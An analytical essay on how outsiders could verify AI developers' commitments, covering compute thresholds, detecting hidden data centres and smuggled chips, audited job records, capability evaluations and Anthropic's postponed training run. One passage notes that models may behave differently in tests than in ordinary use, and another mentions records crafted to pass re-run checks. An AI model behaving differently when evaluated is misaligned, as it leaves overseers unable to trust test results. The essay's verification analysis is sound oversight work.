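Suppose a developer promises not to train any model with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, roughly the size at which California's law applies. On 10,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the smallest forbidden run would take about 289 days:

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 289 days

The assumed speed is about what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice. Researchers use that chip as a unit of AI computing.

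The forbidden run needs about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with the equivalent of a million H100s has 365 million chip-days a year, so the run would use 0.8 percent of its annual capacity. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the chip time to rule it out. Inspectors at a large reprocessing plant have the same difficulty accounting for plutonium.

Power meters alone will not give that precision. A better method is for the developer to record every job as it runs and file the records with an outside body, which then re-runs a random sample of the jobs on computers both sides trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI, describes a design in which the developer commits to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose. If 0.8 percent of equally sized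 job records are false, a sample of 300 has a 91 percent chance of including one. This works only if false records fail the re-run, and Baker and colleagues list code and data designed to pass such checks as an unsolved problem.

Another method would make large training runs impractical on chips that serve customers. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry a model's answers but not the far larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need to see the cabling but not the code. The method would be less effective if researchers learned to train across slow connections, which they are trying to do for commercial reasons. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because much of it consists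 of a model producing answers.

Undeclared chips are a separate problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a data centre could be before outsiders would miss it. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, also uses cooling equipment to find large sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

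Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 or more H100 chips are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. They acknowledge that the lower figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Counting chips from the factory onwards is more promising, because only a few companies can make them, but it has started late. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They think further research could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, is 66 times the size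 of the cluster in the example.

The AI Futures Project, which has written a scenario about a verified deal between the United States and China, gives more optimistic figures. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising it for a podcast, report the plan's claims that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a hidden project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. But a reader commenting under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of detection.

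At the speed assumed above, 1.5 million chips would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. A hidden project of that size could fall far behind the open ones and still exceed a fixed limit. The optimistic argument therefore works for an agreement meant to keep rivals level, but much less well for one meant to stop anyone from building a particular capability.

An established developer is unlikely to buy smuggled chips, but it could rent computing power that outsiders do not know about. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warned that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it, because some rental deals are secret. The cloud companies' invoices would supply much of that missing information without new technology.

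Employees are probably the best protection against a secret run at a company, since a large run usually involves many engineers. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post, makes the general point that leaks become more likely as more people know about a project and as it becomes more important. This protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people have to know.

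### Better methods and a fixed compute limit

A compute limit is easier to check than most promises because it is a number, but a fixed limit rules out less capability each year. RAND, an American research organisation, reports that the computing needed for language models to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, or fell roughly threefold each year. If that continues, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take a ninth as much in two years, and 10,000 chips will reach it in about 32 days instead of 289.

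| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | Days on 10,000 chips | Chips for a 289-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 289 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 | 3,333 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 | 1,111 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 | 370 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 123 |

After two years, a developer could build what the limit was supposed to prevent with only 11 percent of the permitted computing, and without hiding anything. An inspector could correctly confirm that every run was below 10²⁶ FLOP, but could no longer infer much about danger from that.

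Lowering the limit could compensate for better methods, but a forbidden run would then fit into smaller buildings. In two years it would need only about 1,100 chips running for 289 days, already too few for satellites to pick out reliably. In four years it would need little more than one container of chips. More companies and universities would also own enough chips to break the rule, so inspectors would have to watch many more places and more innocent work.

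Starting with a much lower limit would postpone the problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. At the threefold rate, that limit would postpone the problem about four years longer than a limit of 10²⁶. According to the paper, the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but better methods would make it less effective, and there is no political will for it yet.

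The threefold rate may not last. It is also an average from older language models, so the computing needed for a specific dangerous ability may have fallen faster or slower. Still, even a twofold annual improvement would cut the required computing to a quarter in two years. Any promise with a fixed number therefore needs a date for revising that number, or a separate test of what the resulting model can do.

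### Whether a retained model has the capability

A developer that promises to hold no model with a certain capability has to convince outsiders that it has listed all its models and that none of them has the capability.

It is hard for a developer to prove that its list of models is complete. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on one ordinary drive, so searching the building would be close to useless. Tracking models from the start of training is more practical. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that developers register a cryptographic fingerprint of every saved version with at least one independent body. The fingerprint does not disclose the weights, but any change to the file changes the fingerprint, so an evaluator can later confirm that a model matches the registered version. The method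 does not address extra copies or models that predate the register.

Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests on chips that execute only code both sides have approved and that hide the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. Some Nvidia chips already have a version of this feature. Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a well-resourced government, but most company promises don't require that level of security.

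A successful test shows that a model has an ability. A failed test has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have used poor instructions, given it too few tools or stopped too soon. Suppose a model can carry out a certain attack once in every 1,000 attempts. If evaluators try 300 times, the chance that they see no success is:

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74 percent

Someone who later tries 10,000 times is almost certain to succeed at least once. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. A test result therefore gives only a minimum for what a model can do, and better techniques may later raise that minimum.

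Evaluators can make a negative result more convincing by trying to retrain the model. In Deeb and Roger's unlearning experiments, a test without retraining would have been badly misleading. But retraining requires access to the weights, which developers guard closely. Negative results are also easier to believe for a weak model that fails at much simpler tasks even after serious efforts to train it on them. The answer matters most for models close to the dangerous level, but negative results are least reliable for those models.

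Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, regard the lack of an objective test as the main difference between verifying AI and inspecting nuclear weapons. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could rely on neutron measurements, which any trained expert could check against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for detecting whether an AI system will cause harm. Research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

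They are right about behaviour and capability, but not about computing, which is physical and which they themselves call quantifiable and verifiable. They also suspect that the amount of computing is a better guide to danger in military systems than in general ones, and they want researchers to test this. If it proved true, inspectors could count chips instead of judging models. For now, they compare AI with biological weapons, which have no formal inspection system because a wide range of parties is involved, research skills have spread, and the technology has both civil and military uses. They expect software to be even harder to inspect because it is intangible and changes quickly. They still favour arms control for military AI, but doubt whether diplomats and inspectors are ready for it now.

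### How a developer uses its models internally

A company could keep a model lawfully and openly but break a promise about how its staff use it, such as Anthropic's rule against using a new frontier model for capability research during its first 14 days. Chip counts and satellite images would not reveal a breach, since the same chips may run the model for both permitted and forbidden work.

Usage records are much more informative. MIRI's monitoring design could identify each pass of data through a model, the chip that processed it, and the time. Combined with registered fingerprints, these records could show whether anyone ran the new model in the 14 days. The proposal would also require outside approval before a company used a model internally or released it, so unapproved use would be a clear violation.

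But because the rule exempts safety work, whether a use is allowed depends on its purpose. An engineer who asks the model to speed up training code may be preparing an alignment experiment or the next commercial model, and the code could be identical. Even with perfect records, an evaluator would still be arguing about which uses count as safety work.

An embedded evaluator can read project plans and question the engineers. This is the best available method, but its value depends heavily on the terms of the evaluator's access. METR's terms at Anthropic suit this purpose far better than Transluce's terms at OpenAI, which rule out publishing anything about internal models. A small team that cannot read everything could check projects at random. A developer that mislabeled many projects would then risk being caught, but a few important cases could still go undetected.

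Interviews help because people maintaining a false story may contradict one another. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors might one day help too, but warn that governments or companies could abuse them. Whistleblowers can report violations that no evaluator thought to ask about. Interviews and whistleblowing both work poorly if only a handful of loyal people know, or if staff expect to lose their jobs for speaking up. Protecting staff from dismissal and letting them report directly to an evaluator would probably improve verification more cheaply than any device.

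### How quickly work could resume

A leading developer could not truthfully claim to need years to resume training, because it still has its chips, data and staff. Outsiders can estimate how long a restart would take, much as analysts estimate breakout time. Chip accounts show how much computing is available, and an embedded evaluator could see how much of a run the company has saved. If a developer stopped the 289-day run when it was 80 percent complete, it would need only another 58 days to finish.

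Pausing one company's training also delays a model by less than the length of the pause if research on better methods continues. Suppose the developer waits a year before starting a training run that would take 289 days today. If methods improve threefold in that year, a run to the same capability takes 96 days. The model is then ready after 461 days instead of 289, a delay of 172 days.

Tom Davidson, a researcher quoted in *Additional research for Plan A*, raises a similar worry about agreements that let countries keep adding chips while restricting research. He calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because governments could quickly turn them to forbidden work if the agreement collapsed. The plan's defense is that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to hidden projects, so letting the open projects grow by adding chips keeps them further ahead. More chips help an honest group stay ahead of a cheat,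 but they also increase the danger if everyone stops complying.

Physical measures can make the restart take longer. Inspectors could watch a company disconnect the fast cables between its chips, or move the chips into separate buildings. A hardware lock could make each chip stop unless it regularly received a new licence from an outside authority. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole monitored site from one place. Inspectors can already verify a shutdown, but it lasts only as long as they stay. It would also stop the company from serving customers, and no developer has offered to stop doing that.

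No comparable method works for verifying knowledge. Evaluators can interview staff and check whether the training team has moved to other jobs, but people can move back within a day. Evaluating the company's models is of little direct use, except for measuring their coding ability, since a company with better coding models could probably prepare a new training run faster.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

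Anthropic decided in November to postpone pretraining its next model until January. The postponement is a useful test case because it is recent, specific and short. The two variables in Vaynman and Volpe's theory of dual-use technology explain why outsiders would struggle to verify that Anthropic kept to it.

Their first variable is how easily an observer can tell forbidden use from permitted use. A data centre pretraining a new model looks the same from a satellite as one serving Claude to customers. A large pretraining run should be conspicuous in the company's scheduling system, because thousands of chips work on one job for weeks. Trial runs for the next model and further pretraining of an existing one are uncertain cases, and Anthropic would have to say whether the postponement covers them.

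The other variable, how widely the technology is integrated into other activities, is less favorable to verification. The same kinds of chips handle customers' data, product development and safety research, so an inspector with full access would see many secrets. A rival company or a foreign government could not expect such access. METR already has much of it and does not compete with Anthropic. This makes inspection less risky for Anthropic, but everyone else has to trust METR's conclusions about material that Anthropic may redact.

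METR could apply The Nuclear Firewall's tests of compatibility, cohesion and consistency. For compatibility, it could check whether the dozens of employees who left model development are doing security and monitoring work. For cohesion, it could ask what Anthropic is doing with any chips it had reserved for the run. For consistency, it could check that the run does not start early without an announcement, and that Anthropic judges its progress in January by the aims it gave in November. That last check is weak without a measurable standard for restarting.

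A training run can also be late because the chips or data are not ready. To find out whether Anthropic gave anything up by postponing the run, METR would need the schedule from before the announcement.

| Part of the promise | Can outsiders verify it? | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| No large pretraining run on Anthropic's known clusters before January | Now, by an embedded evaluator | Job records and interviews with the engineers |
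| No such run on computers rented elsewhere | Partly now, more firmly with new tools | Suppliers' invoices now, a chip registry later |
| The job records are honest | Only with new tools | Network taps or secure processors, and re-running of random samples |
| Employees moved to security and monitoring | Now | Staff lists, project records and interviews |
| The model weights are better protected | Partly now | Outside testers, who can find weaknesses but cannot prove that none remain |
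| Anthropic would otherwise have started the run | Probably not | Earlier schedules would help, but intentions change |
| Nobody is preparing to catch up afterwards | No | A definition of preparation, which the promise does not contain |

Anthropic could make parts of its promise to postpone training easier to verify without new technology. It could state what size of training run the postponement covers, let METR confirm publicly that no such run took place, and publish the conditions for starting training. These steps wouldn't reveal how its models work. Outsiders still couldn't police preparation for the next model, because small experiments and better training data are also useful for current models.
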